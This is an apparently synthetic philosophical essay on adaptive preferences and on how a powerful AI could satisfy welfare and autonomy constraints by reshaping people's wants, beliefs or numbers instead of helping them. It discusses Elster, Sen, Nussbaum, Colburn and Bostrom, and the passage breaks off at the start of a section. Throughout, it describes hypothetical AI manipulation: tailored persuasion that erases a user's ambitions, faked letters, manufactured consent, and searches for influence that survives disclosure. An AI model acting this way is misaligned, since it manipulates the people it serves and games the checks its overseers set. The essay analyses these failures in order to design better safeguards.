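# Adaptive preferences and manufactured consent as ways round welfare and autonomy constraints on AI

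## Two constraints on a powerful AI system, and how changing minds can satisfy both

A welfare constraint on an AI system requires that the people or other minds it affects fare well by some stated standard. An autonomy constraint requires that those minds keep control of their own lives, and is usually worded in terms of their consent, choices, options or power. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, have proposed both kinds of constraint for systems that may one day outmatch anyone who tries to correct them. But a capable enough system can satisfy either constraint by changing the minds and leaving their circumstances as they were. Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in human life, where people's wants can shrink to fit what is available. They call such wants adaptive preferences.

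An optimiser here is a system that searches for the action that scores highest on its objective, within the constraints its builders gave it. It need not be conscious or wish anyone harm.

### Why anyone would impose them

The case for a welfare constraint starts from how powerful AI systems could become. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the problem as one of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than ourselves. If overseers cannot count on being able to intervene later, they have to decide at the design stage how the system will treat people. Russell's own proposal, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is to build machines whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives. That amounts to a welfare standard based on what people want.

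But somebody has to choose the standard, and people disagree about what a good life contains. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that nobody he knew in alignment believed in a single universal set of human values to put into the machine. One purpose of an autonomy constraint is to protect people in case the chosen standard of welfare is wrong, but many people also care about running their own lives for its own sake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a good AI assistant as one that helps a person facing a hard choice to make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which option is best.

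Each constraint seems to rule out a failure that the other might allow. A system that only had to protect people's welfare might confine them for their own good, while one that only had to respect their autonomy might do nothing as they freely ruined themselves.

### Faring well and being in control

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families.

- **Hedonism**: a life goes well for someone to the extent that it holds more pleasure than suffering. Only experiences count, though pleasure here covers every kind of feeling good.
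- **Desire satisfaction**: a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. A want counts as satisfied when the world is as she wants it, whether or not she finds out. Many defenders count only the wants she would have if she were well informed.
- **Objective list**: some things, such as knowledge, friendship and health, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them.

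Under a working definition, a person is autonomous to the extent that she directs her life by her own wants and judgement, has real alternatives to choose among, and is not under another agent's control. This definition depends heavily on what makes a want someone's own, which philosophers disagree about.

Checking either constraint mostly means measuring people's mental states. A hedonist needs to know how people feel, and a desire theorist needs to know whether the world matches what they want. Consent and choice depend on what a person believes and wants at the time. An optimiser that can influence feelings, beliefs and wants can therefore change the result of the check.

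This weakness affects some measures of welfare and autonomy less than others. An objective list that includes health offers some resistance, because a broken leg does not heal when the person stops minding it. A count of the options open to someone also offers some resistance. But other items on an objective list, such as knowledge and friendship, consist partly in states of mind, and a count of options still includes those the person would never think of taking.

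### Ten wants

Suppose a woman has ten equally strong wants, six of which are satisfied. If the welfare standard is the share of her wants that are satisfied, she scores 60%. The other four wants are to finish a degree, see more of her brother, move back to the coast and win a seat on the town council. The system can pay for the degree and arrange the visits, which raises her score to 80%. Or it can talk with her every evening for some months until none of the four matters to her any more. She then has six wants, all satisfied, and scores 100%. If the constraint requires at least 90%, only the evening conversations meet it.

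The autonomy constraint helps less than one would hope, because the system doesn't have to force her to do anything. If the constraint requires consent, the system can first persuade her that these four ambitions are keeping her from peace of mind, and then ask whether she would like help letting go of them. She says yes, and is later glad that she did.

The percentage may seem to be the problem, so the table compares four formulas. It also shows what happens when she is given ten new wants that take no effort to satisfy, such as wanting a glass of water in the morning.

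| Measure | At the start | Meet two more wants | Remove the four unmet wants | Add ten easy wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wants met | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Number of wants met | 6 | 8 | 6 | 16 |
| Number unmet (lower is better) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Met minus unmet | 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Meeting two more wants is the only one of these actions that most people would call help, but it does not rank first on any of the four measures. It would rank first if the system had to score her life by her original ten wants, because it would meet eight of them and either trick would meet six. But then the system would permanently judge her life by the wants she had on the day someone switched it on, including wants she would have dropped after learning more. Choosing which wants to score by is a central difficulty in formal models of systems that can change what people want.

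### Wants, beliefs and the headcount

The evening conversations change what people want. A system could get the same score by changing what people believe, which minds exist, or which minds are counted. Each method would require different safeguards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that what people find instrumentally valuable changes with what they believe. If she wants to live on the coast only for the quiet, and comes to believe that the coast has grown noisy, she will stop wanting to move, even though she loves quiet as much as before. She might also come to believe that a want is satisfied when it is not, for example if the system writes her affectionate letters in her brother's name. A strict desire theorist will say that she still lacks what she wanted, since she wanted her brother, but a system that measures satisfaction by asking her will record a success.

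A ban on lying would stop the letters, but it would not stop all influence, because the way something is described can sway people even when the description is true. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite experiments by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky in which people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told its mortality rate, though the probabilities were identical. Kanwal and Tran draw on this and related research to argue that asking people for their preferences already affects how they form them. If so, there may be no way to find out what people prefer without influencing it.

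The strangest of these routes is to change which minds are counted. Average satisfaction rises if a system creates many contented minds, or if discontented ones drop out of the survey. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an extreme case in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*. An AI whose final goal is pleasure fills the universe with euphoric digital minds and, for efficiency, leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not need. The total rises without any change to what existing people want or believe. A rule about which minds a system may create, destroy or leave out of the sum would cover this case, but a rule protecting mental integrity, which shields existing minds from interference, would not do so by itself.

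### Why search is enough

Bostrom called the general pattern "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter of his book, describes it as an AI doing what its makers asked, but in a destructive way they did not foresee, because that is the easiest way to satisfy the request.

His best-known example is the goal of making people smile. An account published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) follows the attempts to repair this goal. The AI paralyses human faces into smiles because that is more efficient than amusing people. When the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, it can implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them running. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, adds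 that similar issues would arise for a programmer who cared about freedom, human rights or democracy, so the problem extends to the autonomy constraint.

"Perverse" is a slightly unfortunate word, because it suggests that the system means harm. *Edge instantiation*, a page on the same pattern, explains it by the range of things the system searches through, without assuming any perversity in the agent. The page discusses an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to train AI systems to make humans smile, using pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that such a system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. Russell put the point mathematically in a comment for Edge.org. If an objective depends on only k of the n variables that a system can move, the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and some of those may be things we care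 about. In the ten-wants example, the formula measures the fit between the woman's wants and the world but has no term for how much of her old ambition she keeps, so the system can reduce that to zero without lowering the score.

Russell accordingly needs very little for his catastrophe: a highly competent machine, and humans who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly.

According to *Superintelligence 12*, aKnowledgeable system would understand what its makers meant, but its goal would still be the smile rather than the intention behind the request. A reader objected in the comments that anyone able to specify "make ten paperclips" should also be able to specify "and leave the world as it was". This objection has more force today than it had in 2014, because language models now follow instructions in ordinary English. But it leaves open whether training makes a system pursue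 the instruction or the signal that stands in for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train such models, builds a model of people's stated preferences and then trains the AI to score well on that model. A persuasive system can change people's verdicts. So Bostrom's argument applies wherever the score drives the behaviour, though it does not show that every powerful system will behave like his smile-maker.

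His examples concern final goals, whereas a system under a constraint pursues some other goal and only has to meet a minimum standard. This probably makes matters worse, because the system has reason to meet that standard with the fewest resources. Months of conversation may well take fewer than paying for tuition and train fares, let alone securing a council seat that other people also want.

### Russell's warning

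Russell applied the argument directly to preferences. In *Human Compatible*, he says that if an intelligent machine set out to change what humans want, it would do so to make their preferences "easier to satisfy".

Russell thought this had already happened. Social media companies design algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item she is shown. According to Russell, changing the user until her clicks become more predictable is a better way to do this than learning what she likes, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. His argument about incentives is sound, because a good enough maximiser that plans ahead will change the user if doing so raises its score. But whether the algorithms of 2019 were good enough, and whether they had any such effect on politics,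 are empirical questions.

Russell thinks machines cannot treat preferences as sacrosanct, since any useful household robot will alter its owner's preferences just by being there. He separates preference update, in which someone learns more about what she wanted all along, from preference change, which such learning does not explain. To handle preference change, he suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which processes of change are acceptable. Examples of such processes are travelling widely and joining a lively intellectual community, which people expect to leave them better off even though they don't know in advance how their views will change. The evening conversations would fail this test, because the system can predict exactly how they will change the person's views.

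The test is good but limited, because meta-preferences are preferences too. A system that can talk a woman out of standing for the council can presumably also talk her into objecting less to persuasion.

### Preferences as the wrong foundation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the mistake comes earlier, in treating preferences as basic. They call the dominant practice "preferentist". On that approach, aligning an AI system with one person means maximising the satisfaction of her preferences, and aligning it with many people means maximising the satisfaction of their preferences taken together. They argue instead that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. The woman's wish to sit on the council may come from loyalty to her town. If she loses the wish but keeps the loyalty, her satisfaction score improves, but she no longer seeks a role in which she could defend something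 she values.

They also show how the problem can arise in ordinary assistants. An assistant that earns reward for carrying out whatever instruction is in force, and adds up that reward across all instructions over time, has an incentive to steer the user towards easier instructions. They suggest giving the system no preference between different sequences of instructions, so that it works hard within each task but has no incentive to influence which task comes next. They concede that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

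Another repair is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this where a preference changes because someone has learned something. They point out that this approach gives no guidance when a person's values really change, or when her preferences have adapted to an oppressive environment, because then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

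They would align AI systems with standards that suit the systems' social roles, rather than with preferences. A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, which lets a person's values grow through exploration and reflection, respects her autonomy and does not manipulate her. The diagnosis of what is wrong with the satisfaction score is convincing, but the proposed replacement relies mostly on "autonomy" and on a line between legitimate and illegitimate changes of value. They do not define autonomy, and they admit that it is not obvious how to draw the line.

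Kanwal and Tran try to say more about where the line falls. They propose that designers deliberately control how a system shapes what people want, since any system that structures people's interactions will shape it anyway. They ask that people's values develop in ways that are coherent, well grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation and reflectively endorsed. The last condition still doesn't rule out adaptive preferences, since the woman who gave up her four ambitions also endorses the change on reflection.

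## Adaptive preferences: wants that shrink to fit what is available

People who cannot have something often come to want it less, even without a machine to persuade them, and may end up sure that it was never worth having. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether these adaptive preferences deserve less weight than others. Any constraint on AI that relies on satisfaction or endorsement depends on the answer.

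### The fox and the grapes

The standard example is Aesop's fable of a hungry fox who finds that he cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used it to challenge utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If people adjust their wants to what they can get, why should those wants decide what they get? Suppose somebody bars the fox from the vineyard. The utilitarian records no loss, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he was convinced that he would never taste them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping him out.

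On Elster's account, a preference is adaptive when a person has it because she believes other options are closed, not because of anything good about the option she has. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, quotes Elster's description of the process as purely causal and as working "behind the back" of the person. Wanting what one cannot have is uncomfortable, and the discomfort goes away if the want does. The fox who cannot reach the grapes stops wanting them without deciding to.

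The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case, in which people's preferences adapt without limit. Any policy would then satisfy them, so the instruction to satisfy preferences would no longer favour one policy over another. A utilitarian legislator would have no basis for choosing, but an optimiser that also had to keep costs down could pick the cheapest policy.

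Elster distinguished adaptation from several other processes that can change a person's preferences in the same way. Take a woman who used to want a house on the coast and no longer does. She may have known she could never afford one and deliberately cultivated a love of the hills behind her town. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy. She may have learned something about living on the coast, perhaps by renting a cottage there for a wet winter. She may have signed a long lease inland to stop herself wavering, which is precommitment, because she limited her own options on purpose. Or an estate agent with inland houses to sell may have manipulated her. In adaptation, neither she nor anyone else sets out to change her preference, and she learns nothing new about life by the sea.

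Elster distinguished adaptation from manipulation. Resigned subjects are easier to rule, but the ruler's benefit does not show that the ruler caused their resignation, since people who cannot escape hardship can invent a justification for it themselves.

Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by looking at what happens when the option returns. If the woman inherits money and is visiting seafront houses within the week, her indifference was probably adaptive. If the wet winter had taught her that she hates the damp, the money would make no difference. The test is less reliable when the want doesn't return, because a want may just have been gone too long to come back, as can happen to people who have been poor all their lives.

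Elster also asked whether the person was free to do otherwise. If she prefers to live inland and knows she can afford to live elsewhere, necessity cannot explain her preference. This rules out adaptation, but an advertisement might still explain the preference.

Colburn picks out two further symptoms from Elster's discussion. Adaptation tends to make people give up more than their circumstances require, whereas a careful planner can fit her wants to her possibilities exactly. Adaptation also tends to make people value what is out of reach less, whereas planning makes them value what is within reach more. Colburn doesn't think Elster meant either contrast as a definition, and neither would make a reliable test, since a clumsy planner can also give up too much.

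### Contentment under deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen showed how adaptive preferences can mislead a government about who is ill. In 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, a survey at Singur, near Calcutta, asked widows and widowers about their health. According to *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), 48.5% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of the widows did, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illnesses. A health service that relied on these reports would have sent its doctors to the men. Sen's explanation is that women in these families were used to going without and expected much less.

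The gap is too wide to be easily explained by chance, but the answers alone don't show why the widows gave them. Some may have had a lower standard of good health. Others may have known they were ill but thought it improper or pointless to complain to a stranger with a questionnaire. Only a lowered standard would be an adaptive preference. Sen's argument against measuring welfare by satisfaction holds in both cases, since doctors guided by the answers would go to the wrong patients. The difference matters to anyone trying to improve the measure, because a more tactful interviewer might overcome reluctance but could not correct for a lowered standard.

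The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capabilities approach to justice with Sen, collected cases from conversations in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband and regarded the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men and with no prospect of promotion, and she did not protest because she saw that as how things were. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) describes another group, in the state of Andhra Pradesh, who had no electricity, teachers or buses and did not think this bad because they had never known anything else.

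These cases don't fit Elster's model neatly. The fox wanted the grapes and then stopped, but the women in Andhra Pradesh may never have wanted a bus. If so, they had no want to suppress, and the reversal test has nothing to bring back. If their contentment is a problem, it must be for some reason other than the loss of an earlier preference.

Nussbaum draws that conclusion. She thinks a change of preference is bad only when it leaves someone preferring what she should not prefer. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird spares himself a lifetime of frustration, and an adult who no longer hopes to be the best opera singer in the world is no worse off, even if she never noticed the hope fading. To say what people should prefer, Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be certain things. They include being well nourished and healthy, being safe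 from assault, reasoning about one's own life and forming emotional attachments. A government owes everyone these opportunities whether or not they ask for them, but people may choose not to use them. Someone who fasts for religious reasons still has the opportunity to be well nourished, as long as food is available to her.

Elster tests a preference by how the person came to have it (a history condition), while Nussbaum tests it by what it is for (a content condition). To defend the content condition, Nussbaum describes educational videos in which SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, encouraged women to see that they had more options than they thought. Most people regard the resulting change in the women's preferences as progress. But suppose the videos had taught the women that they should stay indoors all day, or that they were made for physical abuse. Nobody would call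 that progress, so Nussbaum infers that our approval rests on an implicit view about which things are worth wanting.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* gives a counterexample to the other kind of condition. One person, with other options and under no pressure, enters a religious order and chooses a life without material comforts. A woman in a patriarchal society prefers the same lack of comforts, but only her preference looks suspect. So neither kind of condition seems to be enough by itself.

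### A defect of autonomy

Elster thought adaptive preferences undermine autonomy. Colburn agrees, but argues that Elster cannot explain why. Elster describes autonomy as whatever remains after we discard desires shaped by certain bad mechanisms. That makes the explanation circular, because we would need to know what autonomy is before we could use it to show that a mechanism is bad.

Colburn also thinks that Elster failed to separate adaptation from character planning, which he needs to do if only one of them is objectionable. Calling adaptation "causal" doesn't help, since character planning has causes too. Calling it unconscious is too broad, because people also become hungry and sleepy without planning to. Elster's most promising suggestion was that adaptive preferences are shaped by drives, while planned ones are shaped by meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer.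 Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she was brought up to be obedient and wants to be the kind of wife who has no such rebellious wants. If her wish to be obedient wins, a meta-preference has shaped a lower one, and by Elster's test the result should count as healthy planning. But she may have acquired that wish by adapting to a society with little room for independent women.

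Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. A person fails to decide for herself when her commitment has a covert explanation, meaning one that would stop being the explanation if she knew it. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people leave their seats wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If the manager tells them about the frames, they may still want it or they may disown the craving, but either way the hidden frames no longer explain a sincere preference. The fox's belief that the grapes are sour also has a covert explanation, since he can't go on believing it once he sees that his only reason is that they are out of reach. A character planner, by contrast, can know exactly what she is doing and still carry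 on.

Colburn's test is better than asking whether an influence is unconscious, because hunger passes it (people stay hungry after learning how hunger works) and the subliminal advertisement fails it. It also suggests something like an experiment, in which we disclose the influence and see whether it still works. Crisp applied the same idea to a cosmetics brand that trades on customers' unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to buy the brand's make-up would be funny but wouldn't persuade them.

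Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replied that Colburn had not established that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Some cases support Bruckner. Suppose a man takes up the cello because, without knowing it, he wants to impress his dead father. If he found out, he would need some other reason to go on playing, so the explanation is covert in Colburn's sense. Yet few people would say his love of the cello is defective or that he would be better off without it. Bruckner thinks many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and he would sort the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. That avoids condemning the cellist's preference, but it gives little protection to someone whose judgment has adapted along with her wants.

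Colburn (2015) later extended his test from autonomy to welfare in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*. He proposes that satisfying a preference improves someone's life only if the preference has no covert explanation. This would let a desire theorist keep most of her theory and exclude the suspect desires when counting welfare.

### A defect of welfare, or evidence of injustice

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about international development, prefers to define adaptive preferences in terms of welfare rather than autonomy. She considers a preference suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing. She worries that calling deprived people's autonomy defective encourages outsiders to discount whatever they say about their own lives. She starts by presuming that people generally want to flourish,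 so an aid worker who meets a woman apparently choosing hunger should first look for what is preventing her from flourishing.

In Khader's reading, Sen's widows look much less like the fox. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* reports Khader's view that a widow who gives her food to her children may be responding sensibly, without fooling herself, to a situation she cannot change. She may care more about the children than about herself, or she may expect them to look after her when she is old.

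But if the widow is right about her own interests, it seems harder to explain why policy should ignore her contentment. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes two meanings of the term. A preference is *well-being adaptive* if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because she formed it irrationally. It is *justice adaptive* if it is a poor guide to what she and others are entitled to. A kidnap victim who has grown fond of her captor has a preference that is adaptive in both senses, because she would be better off wanting her freedom and getting it, and she is also entitled to it. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he would be better off wanting the grapes and reaching them but is not entitled to them. The prudent widow's preference is only justice adaptive, because she knows her own interests but her willingness to go hungry doesn't show how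 much food widows are owed.

Under the proposed test for justice adaptiveness, a preference is adaptive if the person lacked a central capability when she formed it. This is partly a history condition and partly a content condition, since it depends on how the preference arose but also requires a list of capabilities. The test avoids a circularity that threatens Nussbaum's version, in which people help decide what goes on the list only if they already value what is on it. Under the proposed test, people must have had an opportunity before they reject it, but they don't need to value it.

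The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks the capabilities approach gets disability badly wrong. Many disabled people say they flourish and would not choose a different body. If having a disability means lacking a basic good such as physical health, Nussbaum must dismiss their satisfaction as a way of coping with tragedy. Barnes would distrust a preference only where it comes from something external, such as a social distortion or a wrong done by other people. Captivity is external in this way, but Barnes sees a disability as a fact about the person, like their sex or sexuality.

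*What are Adaptive Preferences?* concedes that dismissing such people would be insulting, but denies that the theory requires it. A deaf person can exercise the capability to use her senses without using all five. She does lose other things, such as education or a part in politics, but much of that loss comes from institutions that other people built for the hearing, and few deaf people claim to enjoy being excluded. So she has the capabilities that matter, except where society withholds them, and her preference for a deaf life counts. Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, because they remove central capabilities whatever society does. This reply deals with most of Barnes's cases, but it depends heavily on how broadly one describes each capability on the list, since someone who described this one as "hearing" would reach the opposite verdict.

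All these diagnoses assume that adaptive preferences form a category worth diagnosing, but Dale Dorsey calls them a red herring. On his view, whenever we are right to discount a preference, something other than its adaptiveness explains why. The kidnap victim is in danger, the fox has a false belief about fruit, and the widow is short of food. We can describe each of these faults without mentioning adaptation. His claim is hard to rebut as an account of what makes a preference bad, especially since nobody objects to the child who gives up on flying. But adaptation can still be a useful warning sign. Someone who hears that 2.5% of a malnourished group reports poor health has good reason to weigh them.

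Discounting what people want can also be disrespectful, even if nobody is coerced. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. The state shows *primary recognition respect* by letting people live according to their own convictions. Nussbaum's list meets this standard because it obliges governments to provide opportunities that people are free to decline. The state shows *secondary recognition respect* by treating people as authorities on their own good, and Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum fails this standard. If the state declares that certain capabilities make a life human, it officially treats a citizen who sees no value in one of them as mistaken about her own humanity. Terlazzo compares two American founding documents. The constitutional rule that each state has two senators only settles how people who disagree can govern themselves together, but the Declaration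 of Independence presents the claim that all men are created equal as a moral truth, which implies that citizens who don't believe it are wrong.

Most people will probably feel that the Declaration was right to do that, and Terlazzo allows that other obligations can sometimes override this kind of respect. She also sees a gentler definition that Nussbaum's later work might have adopted. Under it, a person's lack of desire for something on the list is adaptive only if she never had the opportunity for it. This is close to the justice diagnosis. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, argues that theories built to reduce oppression should borrow from the more carefully developed theories of well-being, though she points out that these have faults that only show up in political use.

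Terlazzo directs the complaint at states and would not extend it to individuals, since any of us is free to think that a neighbour is wasting her life. An AI system that applied one standard of welfare to millions of people would be much more like a state than a neighbour in this respect.

### When someone causes the adaptation on purpose

Nobody plans the change in what Elster's fox wants, but an optimiser trying to protect a satisfaction score could plan such a change in people. It could do so in at least two ways, both of which combine adaptation with manipulation. It could close off an option, or let people believe the option was closed, and wait for them to stop wanting it. The want would then shrink as Elster described, but the optimiser would have arranged the shortage for that purpose. Or it could leave every option open and work on the want directly, as in the evening conversations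 that led the woman with ten wants to give up her four unmet ambitions.

The table shows what each account implies about the direct method, both when it is used secretly and when it is used openly, and about a system that makes people content with too little food.

| Account | What it examines | Secretly wearing down a want | Openly talking someone out of a want | Contentment with too little food |
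|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Whether closed options explain the preference | Misses it, since the option is open | Misses it | Catches it if the shortage came first |
| Colburn | Whether the influence must stay hidden to work | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it if the method is covert |
| Khader | Conflict with basic flourishing, and bad conditions when the preference formed | Misses it unless she ends up badly off | Misses it unless she ends up badly off | Catches it |
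| Nussbaum | What the preference is for | Catches it only for things on the list | Catches it only for things on the list | Catches it |
| *What are Adaptive Preferences?* | Whether she had the central capabilities at the time | Misses it if she had them | Misses it if she had them | Catches it |
| Barnes | Whether a wrong by others produced the preference | Catches it if the secrecy wrongs her | Depends on whether the persuasion wrongs her | Catches it |

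The food column is somewhat reassuring. An optimiser that starved people and then soothed them would fail nearly every test, since these accounts were designed for deprived people who don't complain. The two middle columns are more worrying, because there the person keeps her health and her options and loses only her ambitions.

Elster's tests do worst in this case. The woman passes the test of freedom to do otherwise, because she could have moved to the coast or stood for the council at any time. The reversal test doesn't apply, because there is no option to restore, and it would be a poor audit even if it did. A system that had to keep satisfaction high for years would favour lasting changes, because it would have to remove any want that returned. It would therefore tend to choose the changes that look most like learning.

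Colburn's test does much better, because it applies to subliminal advertising as readily as to sour grapes and doesn't depend on any shortage. It is less clear whether it covers the evening conversations. When asked why she gave up the council, the woman says that the ambition was disturbing her peace of mind. That may be true, and it may be why she gave it up. But she came to think so because the system had tried out thousands of possible conversations and chosen the ones most likely to weaken the ambition. Colburn's definition doesn't settle how far back to trace the explanation. Nothing is hidden from her if we stop at her belief about peace of mind, but a great deal is hidden if we go back to how the system chose the conversations, and she might well change her mind on learning that.

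Suppose we go all the way back to requiring the system to disclose its methods. The optimiser would search for methods that work even after disclosure, and there may be plenty. People know that advertisers want their money and buy things anyway. Colburn also notes in a footnote that someone who has failed to reshape her own character might put herself in the hands of an expert in covert preference change. He still counts this as character planning because she made the decision openly. An optimiser could exploit that exception by persuading the woman to ask for help and then using any technique that works. Colburn can reply that her request must itself be free of covert influence. That seems right, but it makes the test depend entirely on a single moment of consent.

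Using Colburn's test to filter a welfare score leaves another gap. The filter would catch the trick of giving her ten new wants that are easy to satisfy, if the system installed them covertly. (Derek Parfit's case of a person whom someone addicts to a drug and then supplies with it for life is similar.) But the filter examines only her current preferences, and the four ambitions are gone. The six wants that remain are her own, she has had them for years and the system has satisfied them all, so she still scores 100%. To catch the loss, the designers would have to record her earlier wants and check why each one disappeared, including those she dropped for good reasons.

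Nussbaum's list resists the optimiser in a different way. The woman is entitled to an education and to a part in politics whether or not she wants them, so no conversation can reduce what she is owed. This is probably the best protection any of these theories offers. But the list guarantees opportunities, and the easiest way to provide an opportunity is to make sure that nobody takes it up. A town can easily guarantee everyone a fair chance at a council seat if only one person wants it. Nussbaum does require more than a formal right. Terlazzo explains that capability in Nussbaum's sense includes developed abilities, so a child who has a book but cannot read it lacks the capability to read. A system would therefore violate the list if it dulled the woman's capacity to reason about her plans, but it might not if it left her reasoning intact and changed which plans appealed to her. Some of what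 she lost, such as the wish to live by the sea, would not be on any such list.

A pure content condition also permits too many methods. If changing preferences is bad only when people end up preferring the wrong things, then a system is allowed to secretly make people love exercise or take an interest in local politics. Nussbaum's approval of the SEWA videos depends on what they led to, but surely it also matters that the women could watch them, argue about them and switch them off.

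The justice diagnosis has a weakness that only appears over time. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* allows the list of central capabilities to change from one age to another, because it depends on what people can reasonably expect. A sixteenth-century peasant and a widow at Singur in 1944 might have had equally bad health, but only the widow's contentment was justice adaptive, because she could reasonably have expected better. That is sensible when expectations rise with medicine and wealth, but an optimiser could lower them over a few decades. People would still have every capability on the current list, so their preferences would count when it was revised. If they no longer cared about an item, the next list could omit it. The requirement that expectations be reasonable might prevent this, but only if what counts as reasonable does not depend on what people have come to expect.

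The charge of disrespect is weaker when someone else causes the adaptation deliberately. Telling Jayamma that her acceptance of low pay is adaptive suggests that something has gone wrong in her thinking. If we tell the woman with ten wants that a machine spent months removing four of them, we are mainly criticising the machine, and she can accept this without thinking less of her own judgement. Terlazzo's idea of treating people as authorities on their own good even gives us a reason to object to the conversations, since the system set out to change her mind because her judgement was inconvenient. But the charge returns when someone has to decide what to do next, because she is happy as she is. Restoring her old ambitions against her present wishes would override her judgement a second time, and leaving her alone would let the system's changes stand.

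Barnes's test fits the optimiser best of all these tests, although she proposed it for an entirely different purpose. She distrusts preferences that come from wrongs done by other people, and she does not require the person to be poor, deceived or short of options. Her test would therefore cover open persuasion as well as secret influence, wherever the persuasion wrongs someone. But it cannot identify those cases by itself. The woman heard nothing false, and she said yes when the system asked. To show that it wronged her anyway, we would need an account of when such a yes fails to authorise what follows. Philosophers of consent such as David Enoch have taken up that question separately.

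## The experience machine and installed desires: what each theory of welfare lets through

Because it is so hard to tell which preferences to discount, a designer might choose a theory of welfare that does not rely on preferences. Hedonism looks like the simplest option. It counts only how people feel, so nobody has to ask where their wants came from. But an optimiser may be able to produce feelings directly, as the machine does in the best-known objection to hedonism.

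### The machine and the argument

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could give them any experience they wanted by stimulating their brains. A customer would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, she would not know she was there. She would not need to stay outside to look after others, because they could plug in too. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life.

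Nozick expected most people to refuse, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then considered improved machines, including a transformation machine that would turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, and a result machine that would produce in the world any result we would have produced. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live our lives for us.

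In Nozick's 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and the customer enters for the rest of her life and forgets having done so. Nozick was asking whether a life in the machine would be the very best life, or tie for best, as it would if only feelings mattered. He added that he was not comparing it with a life of torture.

The argument against hedonism can be set out in six steps.

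1. If hedonism is true, a life with a better balance of pleasure over pain is better for the person who lives it.
2. The machine would give most people a better balance than they would otherwise get.
3. So if hedonism is true, most people would be better off in the machine.
4. Most people, thinking only of their own good, would choose to stay out.
5. The best explanation of their choice is that contact with reality is good for them, apart from any pleasure it brings.
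6. So hedonism is probably false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* prefers this version to one that moves directly from what most people value to what is valuable. Most people value wealth, for example, but it does not follow that anyone who doesn't is mistaken.

Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, thinks the argument relies on two meanings of "matter". Whether it rains today may matter to me because some of my hopes depend on the weather, without rain being part of my welfare. Refusing the machine shows that we care about more than our experiences, but showing that everything we care about is good for us requires a further argument, which a desire theorist could supply. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, accordingly argues that the thought experiment presupposes a desire theory and so cannot support any theory of welfare.

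Nozick had answered this in 1989, when he wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He denied that he was faulting the machine for failing to give us what we desire. This answers Baber, but Nozick's claim still rests on a judgement that he expects readers to share, so it matters whether they do, and why.

The argument also threatens any other theory on which only mental states count, such as a version of desire theory on which people need only believe that they have what they want. In practice, a system that measures welfare by asking people whether they are satisfied uses something close to this version of desire theory.

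### What people choose

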